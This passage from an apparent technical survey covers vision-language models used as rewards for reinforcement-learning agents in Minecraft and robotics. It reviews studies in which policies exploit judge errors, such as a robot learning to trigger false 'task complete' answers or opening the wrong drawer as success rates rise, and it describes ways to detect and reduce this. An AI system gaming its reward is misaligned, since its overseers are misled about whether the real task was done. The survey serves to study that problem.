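Their argument builds on a 2021 analysis by Cheng and colleagues of learning with such estimates. It puts an upper limit on the loss that comes from using the estimate, and the limit depends on the sum of two terms:

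$$B_1 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\sum_{t\ge1} (\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t) - h(s_t)\big), \qquad B_2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{t\ge1} \gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t) - \tilde V^*(s_t)\big)$$

Here the agent relies less on the estimate as β increases from 0 to 1, and $\tilde V^*$ is the highest return under the altered reward. $B_1$ measures underestimation along the best policy's route, and $B_2$ measures overestimation in the states that the agent's current policy visits. A pessimistic estimate keeps $B_2$ at or below zero, but overestimated states can make it positive. Unlike missing rewards, overestimated states attract the agent during training, so it visits them more often and $B_2$ may grow further.

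This feedback plausibly explains the cliffs and the locked door, but the proof supports that explanation less than it seems to, because it compares upper limits on the loss, and a higher limit doesn't mean a higher actual loss. Huang and colleagues therefore conclude only that false positives can "potentially" slow learning. Missing rewards also have a downside, because they raise $B_1$.

Missing rewards can break the pessimism condition too. Suppose the goal is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent is two steps away, so the true value is about 0.98. If the estimate is right for this state but wrongly 0 for the next one, the left side of the condition is 0 and the right side is 0.98. The condition fails even though the estimate isn't too high for any state. Huang and colleagues' formula for h is zero in every state that doesn't complete an instruction, so it can have these gaps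 even when every reward is correct.

The argument also assumes that the state shows whether the agent has carried out an instruction. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a gap for ELLM-, because it scores a stretch of behaviour. They also add the similarity reward directly to the success reward, whereas potential-based shaping would leave the best policy unchanged, because even a badly overestimated potential cancels out over the episode.

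They also warn that their tasks may exaggerate the harm, because they deliberately chose long tasks with extremely sparse rewards. They note that rewarding partly correct behaviour can help exploration in other cases. Hunting a chicken that starts nearby is a much shorter task than escaping the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, so the size of the effect may not carry over to Minecraft.

### Larger and generative models

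A generative vision-language model can answer a question about a video instead of comparing two embeddings, so it might detect that the bucket is still empty. Several experiments from 2026 tested such models as rewards for robots.

*RoboReward* (2026) documents scoring errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google DeepMind's robotics model. One robot pulled a drawer open and received 2 out of 5, while another received full marks for holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of placing it on the towel. Some errors occurred while robots were learning from the scores, but the examples don't show that a robot had learned to produce incorrect rewards.

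*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a robot on a simulated assembly task, using only a pretrained vision-language model's yes-or-no answers about whether the robot had finished as the reward. The reward rose during training while true success stayed at zero. The model often judged the task complete when it wasn't, and the policy learned to bring about those mistakes.

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and several specialised reward models on 40 robot tasks. The robots started from random behaviour, and their only reward came from the model being tested. They learned at most nine tasks with any one of these models. Schroeder and colleagues report that policies quickly found behaviour that the general-purpose models wrongly scored as success. Newer models may make fewer such errors. The setting was also harsher than the Minecraft experiments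 with a success bonus, because nothing corrected the robot when the model was wrong.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models exploited rewards less, but scale did not eliminate the problem. It examined models that answer questions about images, such as reading a value from a chart. A model could earn full reward for a correct answer while inventing the visual evidence for it. These models don't act in a world, so the result is weak evidence of how often a Minecraft agent would exploit a larger judge.

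### When success and exploitation rise together

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that success rates and reward hacking can increase together. They asked a robot to open the middle drawer. It already succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and in another 14.1% it failed but pulled the upper drawer further open. They then continued its training with different rewards and measured the results from the simulator's internal data. The table gives changes in percentage points.

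| Training reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, a learned reward model | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, a learned reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Only the reward differed, so the robot's general improvement can't explain why it opened the wrong drawer more often. The same increase appeared on a real robot. Over 120 trials per reward, it opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials after training with Robometer and in 10.0% after training with the simulator's measure. The rate before training was 8.3%.

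Robometer scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure just 54% of the time, little better than chance. On the usual test, which compares a randomly chosen success with a randomly chosen failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time, but most of those failures were attempts that achieved almost nothing, which are easy to recognise.

To explain the result, Luo and colleagues use a known formula for training with a penalty on moving away from the starting policy. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy changes the probability of each outcome o from p to p′:

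$$p'(o) \propto p(o)\,e^{r(o)/\beta}$$

Suppose that 17% of attempts initially succeed and score 0.6, 14% involve the wrong drawer and score 0.55, and the remaining 69% score 0.2. With β at 0.5, successes rise to 28% and wrong-drawer attempts to 21%, while the other failures fall to 51%. Wrong-drawer attempts become more common, even though they score lower than successes, because they score higher than the other failures.

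The researchers applied this reasoning to a second task, where the robot had to stack a particular cube. Before training, they predicted that Robometer's reward would make the robot stack the wrong cube more often in one of three arrangements. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two.

A Minecraft agent told to hunt a cow could similarly learn to hunt both cows and sheep. Its success rate would improve, so a researcher who looked only at that rate wouldn't notice that the agent also hunts sheep. The formula is less reliable for an agent that starts from random actions, because it assumes that the starting policy already produces each outcome sometimes and changes fairly little during training.

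### How to detect exploitation

The basic check is to plot the similarity return and independently verified success during training. If the similarity return rises while success stays flat, as in the assembly task, the policy is probably exploiting the score. If neither rises, the reward may be too noisy or the agent may not have explored enough. For item-acquisition tasks, success can be verified independently by checking the inventory.

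The similarity return can be misleading because it also depends on episode length. An agent that learns to stay alive gets a higher return even if what it sees doesn't change, and an agent that learns to milk a cow quickly gets a lower one because success ends the episode. It helps to also plot the average similarity reward per step and to leave the success bonus out of both curves.

Researchers should also compare the trained agent with the one they started from. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* uses the newly rewarded failure rate to separate failures that training caused from weaknesses the model already had. Luo and colleagues made a similar comparison by testing the agent from the same starting situations before and after training. In one set of five training runs, 302 ordinary failures became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

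The next step is to watch the failed episodes with the highest similarity returns. If an agent exploits the score in 5% of its episodes, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no such episodes. Sorting the failures by similarity return brings them to the top. A few of these clips and their scores would have shown whether the chicken hunter's reward really came from the sky.

The behaviors people find when reviewing failed episodes should be counted separately, under labels such as "hit a sheep" or "opened the upper drawer". A single success rate or a single accuracy figure for the reward model groups these episodes with ones in which the agent did nothing. Successful episodes need checking too, since a robot can open both the right drawer and the wrong one in the same attempt.

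When no program can check success, as with building a haunted house, the final judge should be a person or a model that played no part in training. A second model trained on the same videos is a weak safeguard because it may make the same mistakes. The judge also becomes less independent if researchers use it to choose the best of many training runs, since they will tend to pick runs that happened to benefit from its errors. They can avoid this by choosing the run with one judge and reporting the result from another.

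## Stricter similarity rewards and learned measures of progress

To stop agents from exploiting similarity scores, researchers have tried making the reward harder to earn or replacing the score with a model that estimates progress. A stricter reward removes some false positives, but an agent that starts with random actions may never earn it, which is also the weakness of a success-only reward.

### A reward of 0 or 1

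Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, used CLIP to decide whether an agent had reached its goal. They computed the goal's probability p as Fan and colleagues had done, by comparing the current image with the goal and with a fixed sample of other goals. The agent's reward is 1 if p is above a threshold β and 0 otherwise:

$$r_t = \mathbb{1}(p_t > \beta)$$

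In the earlier example with four prompts, a view of a cow gave "milk a cow" a probability of 0.44. DIRECT gives the agent a reward of 0.19 at every step for that view, while a threshold of 0.5 gives it no reward.

The episode ends with the first reward, so an agent cannot build up a large return by staring at something, and a false positive earns at most 1. But a false positive also ends the episode before the agent can do the real task, and if the agent can reach it sooner than the goal, discounting makes it the better choice.

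Baumli and colleagues trained agents without any success reward in Playhouse, a simulated home where the agents had to find, lift or move objects, and in AndroidEnv, an emulated phone where they had to open apps. They recorded true success only to evaluate the agents. True success rose with CLIP's reward, though a gap between the two remained, and they saw no reward hacking within their training budget. These tasks suit CLIP fairly well because an open app fills the whole screen and an agent that has found an object sees it up close, whereas milk in a bucket is a small detail.

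Increasing model size from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made the rewards more accurate on fixed recordings and the agents trained with those rewards more successful. Goals that described the finished state, for example as a screenshot of the app on Android, worked better than commands to open the app, probably because CLIP learned from captions, which describe pictures.

This method needs no human labels, but it needs a list of goals that the agent can achieve in that environment, and someone has to choose β. It reduces false positives but doesn't provide an earlier signal, so the agent still has to reach a rewarded view by chance. The method is therefore best understood as a substitute for a success check where one can't be programmed.

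### Calibrating the threshold

Huang and colleagues, who had traced their agents' poor results to false positives, developed a reward called BiMI (binary mutual information). They score correct pairs of clip and instruction, then choose a threshold q that a given share of the pairs reach. With 100 correct pairs and a target of 90%, q is the score that 90 of the pairs reach. The agent receives a single reward of 1 when its score for the current instruction first reaches q, whereas the earlier similarity rewards continued until they reached a cap.

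The calibration limits how often the model misses a correct clip, provided the agent's clips resemble the examples, but not how many wrong clips pass. If a clip of falling off a cliff scores as high as one of climbing down a ladder, the fall still earns the reward.

The second part of BiMI deals with instructions that the model detects too often. Let p be the share of steps, in the previous round of training, at which the score for an instruction reached the threshold. The reward becomes

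$$r = \max\big(\mathbb{1}(\text{score} \ge q) - p,\ 0\big)$$

If the model detects "climb the ladder" at 80% of all steps, whatever the agent is doing, the reward for that instruction drops to 0.2. An instruction that the model detects at 1% of steps keeps a reward of 0.99. However, frequent detections can be correct, so the reward also shrinks for an agent that has properly learned an instruction and stays in the situation it describes.

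The agents also received a reward for reaching the final goal. The next table gives their scores in the three games. A higher score means the agent reliably completes more kinds of subtask. Pixl2R and ELLM- are the two similarity rewards that Huang and colleagues aimed to fix.

| Reward added to PPO | Minigrid | Crafter | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 16.8 | 0.151 |
| Exploration bonus | 55.5 | 19.7 | 0.174 |
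| Pixl2R | 12.4 | 9.4 | 0.142 |
| Pixl2R, calibrated threshold only | 31.2 | 10.7 | 0.137 |
| Pixl2R, full BiMI | 37.5 | 8.0 | 0.162 |
| Pixl2R, full BiMI, exploration bonus | 57.7 | 11.0 | 0.267 |
| ELLM- | 19.4 | 10.8 | 0.150 |
| ELLM-, calibrated threshold only | 29.7 | 11.1 | 0.151 |
| ELLM-, full BiMI | 33.6 | 9.4 | 0.156 |
| ELLM-, full BiMI, exploration bonus | 56.2 | 13.1 | 0.279 |

In Minigrid, BiMI tripled Pixl2R's score and brought both similarity rewards above plain PPO. However, the exploration bonus alone reached 55.5, and adding a similarity reward repaired with BiMI raised that by only about one or two points. BiMI mainly stopped the similarity reward from hurting performance in Minigrid. But in Montezuma's Revenge, agents with BiMI and the exploration bonus scored over 50% higher than agents with the bonus alone. They rarely earned reward for falling off cliffs, and they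 learned to fetch the key in the first room more often.

In Crafter, the calibrated threshold raised the scores slightly, but the penalty for frequent detections lowered them below the starting point. Every variant, including those with the exploration bonus, scored below plain PPO's 16.8. The list of instructions leaves out the zombies, and a better threshold cannot correct that omission, which may account for some of the gap.

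BiMI removes false positives but also makes rewards rarer, so it depends heavily on a separate bonus for exploring. The threshold adds almost no computation, but setting it requires correct examples. Huang and colleagues took these from expert play and labelled them using the games' internal data.

### Correcting the score during learning

An agent's own attempts can also supply examples. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combined a success reward with a similarity reward weighted at 0.05, and also used the success check to correct the similarity score. It left the vision-language model unchanged and added two small networks, one to adjust the model's image embeddings and one to adjust its text embeddings.

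These networks learn by ranking. Take an image a that should score higher than an image b. The training loss is

$$\ell(a, b) = \max\big(0,\ r(b) - r(a) + \delta\big)$$

where r is the adjusted similarity score and δ is the margin by which a should win. If a scores 0.32, b scores 0.30 and the margin is 0.1, the loss is 0.08, and training widens the gap until it reaches the margin. Images from successful attempts have to outrank images from failed ones, and within a successful attempt, later images have to outrank earlier ones.

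This labelling is crude because it treats every image from a failed attempt as a bad example. If the robot almost grasped the handle, some of those images may be nearly the same as images from a successful attempt. The method also requires at least one success. Before the first success, Fu and colleagues can use a picture of the finished task, if they have one, and rank images by how close their embeddings are to the picture's.

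To reach the first success, FuRL trains one policy on the success reward alone and another on both rewards. The policies take turns within an episode, each acting for a random number of steps, and both learn from all stored experience. If the similarity reward has led one policy into a dead end, the other may get the robot out of it. They stop alternating once the agent has collected 2,500 images from successful attempts.

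Fu and colleagues tested this on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, with five training runs each. The table gives the average success rate. Each row from the third onwards adds one element to the row above it.

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Success reward only | 37% |
| Similarity reward only | 0% |
| Success reward and uncorrected similarity reward | 28% |
| … with alternating policies | 54% |
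| … with the corrected score | 70% |
| … with a picture of the finished task | 76% |

(The third row adds its similarity reward to the success reward in the first row, not to the second row.) The uncorrected similarity reward again did worse than no similarity reward. On the door task, for example, the gripper moved to where it should end up after opening the door, without ever touching the handle. The alternation added 26 points and the correction another 16, so much of FuRL's advantage comes from better exploration rather than a better score. When the goal's position changed between episodes, FuRL's lead over success-only training shrank, to 64.6% versus 49.8%.

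No version inserted the peg or picked up and placed an object, the two tasks that require grasping an object and then moving it to a target. FuRL removes some false positives and gives the agent a learning signal earlier, but it can correct the score only with the successes it finds. It adds little computation because it trains two small networks and one additional policy.

### Dividing the task into stages

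Zhou and colleagues designed MARVL to address several causes of error. They found that CLIP grouped robot images by camera position, so they first retrained its image encoder on 500 simulated images taken from several positions. The training splits each image into a code for the scene and a code for the viewpoint. It then tries to generate a picture from the scene code of one image and the viewpoint code of another, which works only if the scene code leaves out the viewpoint. The reward uses only the scene code.

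MARVL next divides the instruction into subtasks, such as moving to the button and then pressing it. Each has its own sentence and a picture of its end state. Let **d** be the difference between the embeddings of the stage's first and last pictures. Before comparing an image's change **x** since the start with the text, the method applies

$$\mathbf{x}' = \alpha\,\frac{\mathbf{d}\,\mathbf{d}^\top}{\|\mathbf{d}\|^2}\,\mathbf{x} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{x}$$

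This keeps the part of the change that points from the first picture towards the last and multiplies the rest by 1 − α. Suppose **d** is (1, 0), so the second number records only background, and α is 0.9. A change of (0.3, 0.8) becomes (0.3, 0.08). If the background number then falls from 0.8 to 0.6, its scaled value falls by only 0.02. Rocamonde and colleagues also projected the image's embedding, but along a line between two sentences. MARVL takes the direction for images from two pictures and separately projects the subtask's sentence along a direction from two sentences.

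Finally, it filters out low scores with a smooth threshold:

$$r_t = \sigma\big(\kappa(\tilde r_t - \theta)\big)$$

σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tilde r_t$ is the score after the projection, and θ is a chosen percentile of the scores in the first 10,000 steps. With κ at 100, a score 0.03 below θ gives a reward of 0.05, and a score 0.03 above it gives 0.95. A score equal to θ gives 0.5, so the choice of percentile matters a great deal. If θ were the 90th percentile, a tenth of the agent's early, mostly random steps would earn at least half the maximum reward.

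Zhou and colleagues combine this score with the success reward, as is usual. On eight Meta-World tasks, agents trained with MARVL learned faster and reached higher success rates than agents trained with FuRL. The MARVL agents matched agents trained with a hand-written dense reward on pressing a button and closing a window, and did better on pushing an object and opening a door. The researchers reported these results as curves over five runs, without final percentages. Without the stages or the projection, agents eventually did as well but took longer. Without the threshold, performance on the button task collapsed.

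The stages supply earlier signal and the threshold removes false positives, but a mistaken match can start the next stage too soon. MARVL moves on when the current view is similar enough to the stage's target picture. Zhou and colleagues collected these pictures by hand from the simulator. In a further test, a language model wrote the stages and an image-editing model drew the pictures, and agents learned even faster on average, though their progress varied more. The pictures take little work to make for a fixed camera on a robot's table. In Minecraft, where each world has different terrain and the player can face any direction, a target picture would match far fewer correct views.

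### Asking which picture shows more progress

Thresholds and corrections still start from the question of how well a picture matches a sentence. A generative vision-language model can answer a different question, namely which of two pictures is closer to the goal. Müller and Kudenko turned such answers into a potential. In RL-VLM-F (2024), Wang, Sun and colleagues had already trained the same kind of network, which gives each image a number r, but they used r directly as the reward. The standard formula for predicting the model's choices from these numbers is

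$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r(i)}}{e^{r(i)} + e^{r(j)}}$$

If one image has an r of 2 and the other an r of 1, the network predicts that the model will choose the first in 73% of comparisons. Training adjusts the r values until the predictions fit the model's choices.

RL-VLM-F needs no success reward or human labels, only the goal in words and many answers from the vision-language model. It provides a learning signal from the first steps, because even two failed attempts usually differ. But it cannot withhold reward when the model is wrong, so it does not by itself remove false positives.

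Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLM-AR3L* that the network's scores also shift as the agent reaches new situations. They scored one expert recording with the network after 512,000 and 942,000 training steps and got quite different curves. An agent that has learned to expect a certain reward for standing beside a cow then has to learn a new value for the same view.

The other weakness is that a single score per image cannot represent progress in tasks that go round in circles. In RingWorld, a small test environment, the agent has to keep moving clockwise around a closed loop. Every clockwise step should count as progress, so each position would need a higher score than the one before it. After a full lap the agent is back at the start, which would need a higher score than itself. Agents trained on a single score per image failed the task.

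VLM-AR3L therefore learns two rewards from the same answers. The absolute reward is the number r for the current image, as in RL-VLM-F. The relative reward comes from a second network that looks at two images and predicts which one the vision-language model would prefer. During learning, it compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier, in both orders:

$$R^{\text{rel}}_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p^+ > 0.52 \text{ and } p^- < 0.48 \\ -1 & \text{if } p^- > 0.52 \text{ and } p^+ < 0.48 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

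Here $p^+$ is the predicted probability that the newer image wins when it comes first, and $p^-$ is the probability that the older one wins when it comes first. The limit of 0.52 is barely above an even chance, so the rule requires little confidence, but it gives no reward if the network's answer changes when the images swap places. The agent's reward is the average of the absolute and relative rewards, after both are scaled to the same range.

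Unlike a potential-based reward, the relative reward does not have to cancel out when the agent returns to an earlier view. This lets it reward lap after lap in RingWorld, but elsewhere an agent could exploit it. For example, an agent could turn away from a cow too gradually for any 16-step comparison to detect, then turn back quickly and earn a positive reward each time. Chen and colleagues don't report such behaviour, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

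### VLM-AR3L in Minecraft

Chen and colleagues tested their method on four of the 2022 MineDojo tasks: milking a cow, shearing a sheep, hunting a cow and fighting a spider. The agent started each task with the right tool and the creature nearby, and episodes lasted up to 500 steps. It learned with PPO from first-person images alone, always in the same world and the same sunflower-covered plains. At each step it picked one of 12 movements or camera turns and one of three mouse options.

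The comparisons came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google announced in December 2024. The researchers chose it after testing ten models on 100 image pairs per task. The second image showed progress in half the pairs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Combat spider | Milk cow | Shear sheep | Hunt cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
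| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82 | 78 | 80 | 76 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision, 4 billion parameters | 63 | 90 | 90 | 66 |
| CLIP | 50 | 62 | 64 | 59 |
| MineCLIP | 45 | 56 | 55 | 39 |

MineCLIP did little better than guessing on milk and wool, and worse on the two fights. It learned from 16-frame clips, so a test on single pairs of images puts it at a disadvantage. Gemini's answers were wrong about one time in five. The trained networks average over many answers, which may explain why agents did better with them than when the vision-language model judged every step directly.

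The next table gives success rates in percent, with the standard error over three training runs.

| Reward | Combat spider | Milk cow | Shear sheep | Hunt cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 84 ± 10 | 37 ± 1 | 47 ± 9 | 15 ± 13 |
| Hand-written dense reward | 99 ± 4 | 38 ± 15 | 67 ± 25 | 58 ± 33 |
| CLIP | 59 ± 16 | 37 ± 0 | 40 ± 16 | 2 ± 2 |
| MineCLIP | 11 ± 9 | 31 ± 9 | 20 ± 0 | 9 ± 8 |
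| RL-VLM-F | 53 ± 36 | 50 ± 32 | 47 ± 38 | 29 ± 22 |
| VLM-AR3L | 85 ± 5 | 95 ± 0 | 70 ± 10 | 52 ± 2 |

VLM-AR3L did best among the rewards that use only images and words, and its results varied much less between runs than RL-VLM-F's. It averaged about 76% over the four tasks, compared with 66% for the hand-written reward and 46% for success alone. Its lead over the hand-written reward comes entirely from the milking task, since the hand-written reward did better on the spider and hunting tasks and the two scored nearly the same on shearing.

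Milking is also the most interesting result for item-acquisition tasks. Nothing in VLM-AR3L's reward is specific to milk, so in principle an agent might get more reward by watching the cow. The agents still milked it far more often than those rewarded only for success.

For the MineCLIP row, Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version of the 2022 method. They used the model's raw score as the reward, without DIRECT's subtraction and cut-off, and left out self-imitation and the success reward. Fan and colleagues had already found that agents learn almost nothing from an uncorrected probability, even with a success reward added. Chen and colleagues also left out CLIP4MC, the retrained MineCLIP, because its weights were not public, and did not include the focal reward. The table therefore shows that VLM-AR3L beats a weak form of similarity reward, but not how it would compare with the stronger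 forms.

The success-only agents milked the cow in 37% of episodes, while those of Fan and colleagues never did. The simpler controls and the single familiar world probably made the task easier. Agents trained with success alone, the hand-written reward or CLIP all finished within a percentage point of each other, and an agent might reach that level here with very little learning. Results for an untrained agent would settle this, but the comparison doesn't include any.

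Chen and colleagues write that they ran five test episodes per saved version of the agent and report the best version of each run. A success rate over five episodes can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, so three runs cannot all have scored 95%. The number of episodes must have been different, or the researchers averaged in some other way. Picking the best version also inflates the results when each test is short. An agent that succeeds half the time will pass all five episodes in about 3% of tests, and over 50 saved versions it has an 80% chance of doing so at least once. The inflation affects every row, but it still makes differences of about ten points hard to trust.

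VLM-AR3L, RL-VLM-F and the success-only reward all succeeded every time on the six robot and control tasks in the same study, which were too easy to show any difference between the three methods.

The method supplies early signal, and the check in both orders removes some false positives. When the researchers dropped that check, performance fell noticeably. Training uses 50 vision-language model comparisons per 1,000 steps, one-twentieth as many as querying at every step. A million steps therefore requires 50,000 comparisons, which take about five hours with Phi-3.5 at 0.38 seconds each. A training run fits on one graphics card and usually takes less than a day.

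### Reward models trained on robot videos

VLM-AR3L learns a new reward for each task while the agent practises. Robotics researchers have instead trained general progress models in advance, on recordings of many tasks. The main obstacle is that most robot recordings show successes, and a model trained only on successes has no examples of what should earn a low score.

*RoboReward* creates such examples from the successes. One method keeps the video and changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot then counts as partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure on "clean the pot on the stove". The other cuts the video short, so the robot never finishes the original instruction. A vision-language model checks each new example and discards any whose score doesn't fit. The training set also includes real failures from RoboArena, a collection of human-scored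 robot tests.

The researchers used 45,072 scored episodes to train two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to rate a whole episode from 1 (no progress) to 5 (finished task). They tested the models on 2,831 episodes whose scores people had checked. The larger model was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Training the smaller model without the invented failures raised its average error from 0.85 to 1.45. On RoboArena's episodes, its error was about 0.80 with or without them, so real failures from one type of robot were enough for that robot but not for others.

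The researchers chose a five-point scale based on a simulation. They trained one model to judge success or failure and others to judge progress, then used each model's judgments as the reward for further training. Robots learned much faster from the progress scores, and five levels worked as well as a continuous scale. Progress scores may have worked better because a wrong yes-or-no answer changes the reward from one extreme to the other, while an error of one level on the five-point scale changes it by a quarter of the range.

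They also found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy on fixed recordings and the success of robots that learned from it. Most of the models were versions of one model saved at different stages of its training, so the correlation doesn't show that accuracy would predict success equally well across models that make different kinds of errors.

The strongest test used a real robot arm and compared rewards from the model with rewards given by a person for each success. The arm started with a policy that already imitated recorded demonstrations, then practised for 6,000 steps with each type of reward. The figures are successes out of 20 attempts.

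| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 2 | 9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 10 | 16 |
| Human | 15 | 18 |

RoboReward-8B fell short of human rewards by five successes (25 percentage points) on the first task and two (10 points) on the second. With only 20 attempts each, the second difference could easily be chance. Its advantage over Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is clearer. RoboReward-8B scores an episode only once, at the end, so it doesn't guide the robot from step to step, but unlike a success check, it ranks the failures. It also produces some false positives. Luo and colleagues found that robots trained on its scores opened the wrong drawer more often.

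Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained models to score progress at single moments, so an agent can be rewarded during the episode. They used recordings from 24 sources (20 robot datasets, two datasets of people handling objects and two simulators). From each recording they took 11 evenly spaced images and labelled them in time order from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This labelling requires no human labour, but it assumes that a robot halfway through a recording is halfway through the task. The recordings are successes or demonstrations, and the researchers added no failures.

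Three versions of an 8-billion-parameter model were trained separately. One estimates progress from 0 to 1, one predicts whether the task is complete, and one picks which of two images is closer to the goal. Training improved their accuracy on new recordings only modestly. The progress model's average error fell from 0.38 to 0.30, and the completion model's accuracy rose from 69.2% to 69.4%.

An error of 0.30 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. If the test images were spread evenly over the 11 labels, a model that always output 0.5 would have an average error of 0.27. But that constant output would be useless as a reward because it would not change when the robot made progress. Learning depends on better situations getting higher scores. In a later test on simulated attempts, the progress model ranked situations correctly, by the simulator's own measure, in 80% to 93% of comparisons.

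Wu and colleagues then used each model as the only reward for PPO, starting from a robot policy trained by imitation. They computed a new score every ten steps and reused it in between. All figures are success rates in percent on a set of simulated tasks.

| Reward for further training | Success |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6 ± 3.3 |
| RoboReward-8B | 53.4 ± 1.9 |
| Same base model without the extra training, progress | 54.4 ± 2.5 |
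| Large Reward Models, comparison | 56.6 ± 1.2 |
| Large Reward Models, completion | 57.0 ± 2.2 |
| Large Reward Models, progress | 58.9 ± 2.2 |
| All three Large Reward Models added together | 55.3 ± 1.9 |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7 ± 1.9 |

The progress model achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that the simulator's exact reward did. But the exact reward added only five points, and the ± values come from repeated tests of a single trained policy per reward, so a second training run might change the ranking of the rewards. Adding the three rewards together did worse than using any one of them alone.

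RoboReward-8B made the robot slightly worse than before, although it had produced good results on the real arm. It had learned to rate whole episodes but here had to give a score every ten steps, so the test provides little evidence about how well it works for its intended use. The test does show that a model that is accurate in one role is not necessarily accurate in another.

Each score takes much longer to compute than MineCLIP's, which took 0.02 seconds in tests by Chen and colleagues. The progress model takes 0.36 seconds per query, and the comparison model takes about 7 seconds because it writes a short explanation first. On real robots, Wu and colleagues avoided the delay by scoring 60 recorded attempts per task afterwards and training the policy to imitate the best ones. Success rates rose on all four tasks, by 12 to 80 percentage points. Because the policy was not trained with reinforcement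 learning, it had no chance to find and exploit the model's errors.

RoboReward uses a good deal of computation to generate examples of failure, which teach the model to withhold reward from an attempt that looks right but isn't. Wu and colleagues instead rely on the order of images within successes, which teaches the model to give early signal but provides no examples of failure. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) aims to combine the two approaches by using synthesised failures to train a dense reward for robots.

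### Scoring failures by their likeness to successes

*SRPO* (2025) scores a robot's failed attempts by how closely they resemble its own successful ones, so it doesn't need a progress model trained on other tasks.

Suppose that in a group of four attempts, one succeeds, one nearly succeeds and two achieve nothing. With a success-only reward, GRPO gives all three failures the same advantage of −0.6, so it discourages the near miss as strongly as the other two. If the failures are instead scored on their resemblance to the success, with 0.6 for the near miss and 0.2 for each of the others, the advantages become about 1.5 for the success, 0.3 for the near miss and −0.9 for the other two.

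The algorithm now learns something from the near miss, but it also makes the near miss more likely. That helps if the robot dropped the object just short of the target, but does harm if the robot made the right movements on the wrong object, since such an attempt may look very much like a success. The method takes its standard from successful attempts, so it has nothing to compare with until the agent first succeeds. It can speed up learning for an agent that already milks the cow occasionally, but it cannot lead an agent to the cow if that agent has never milked one.
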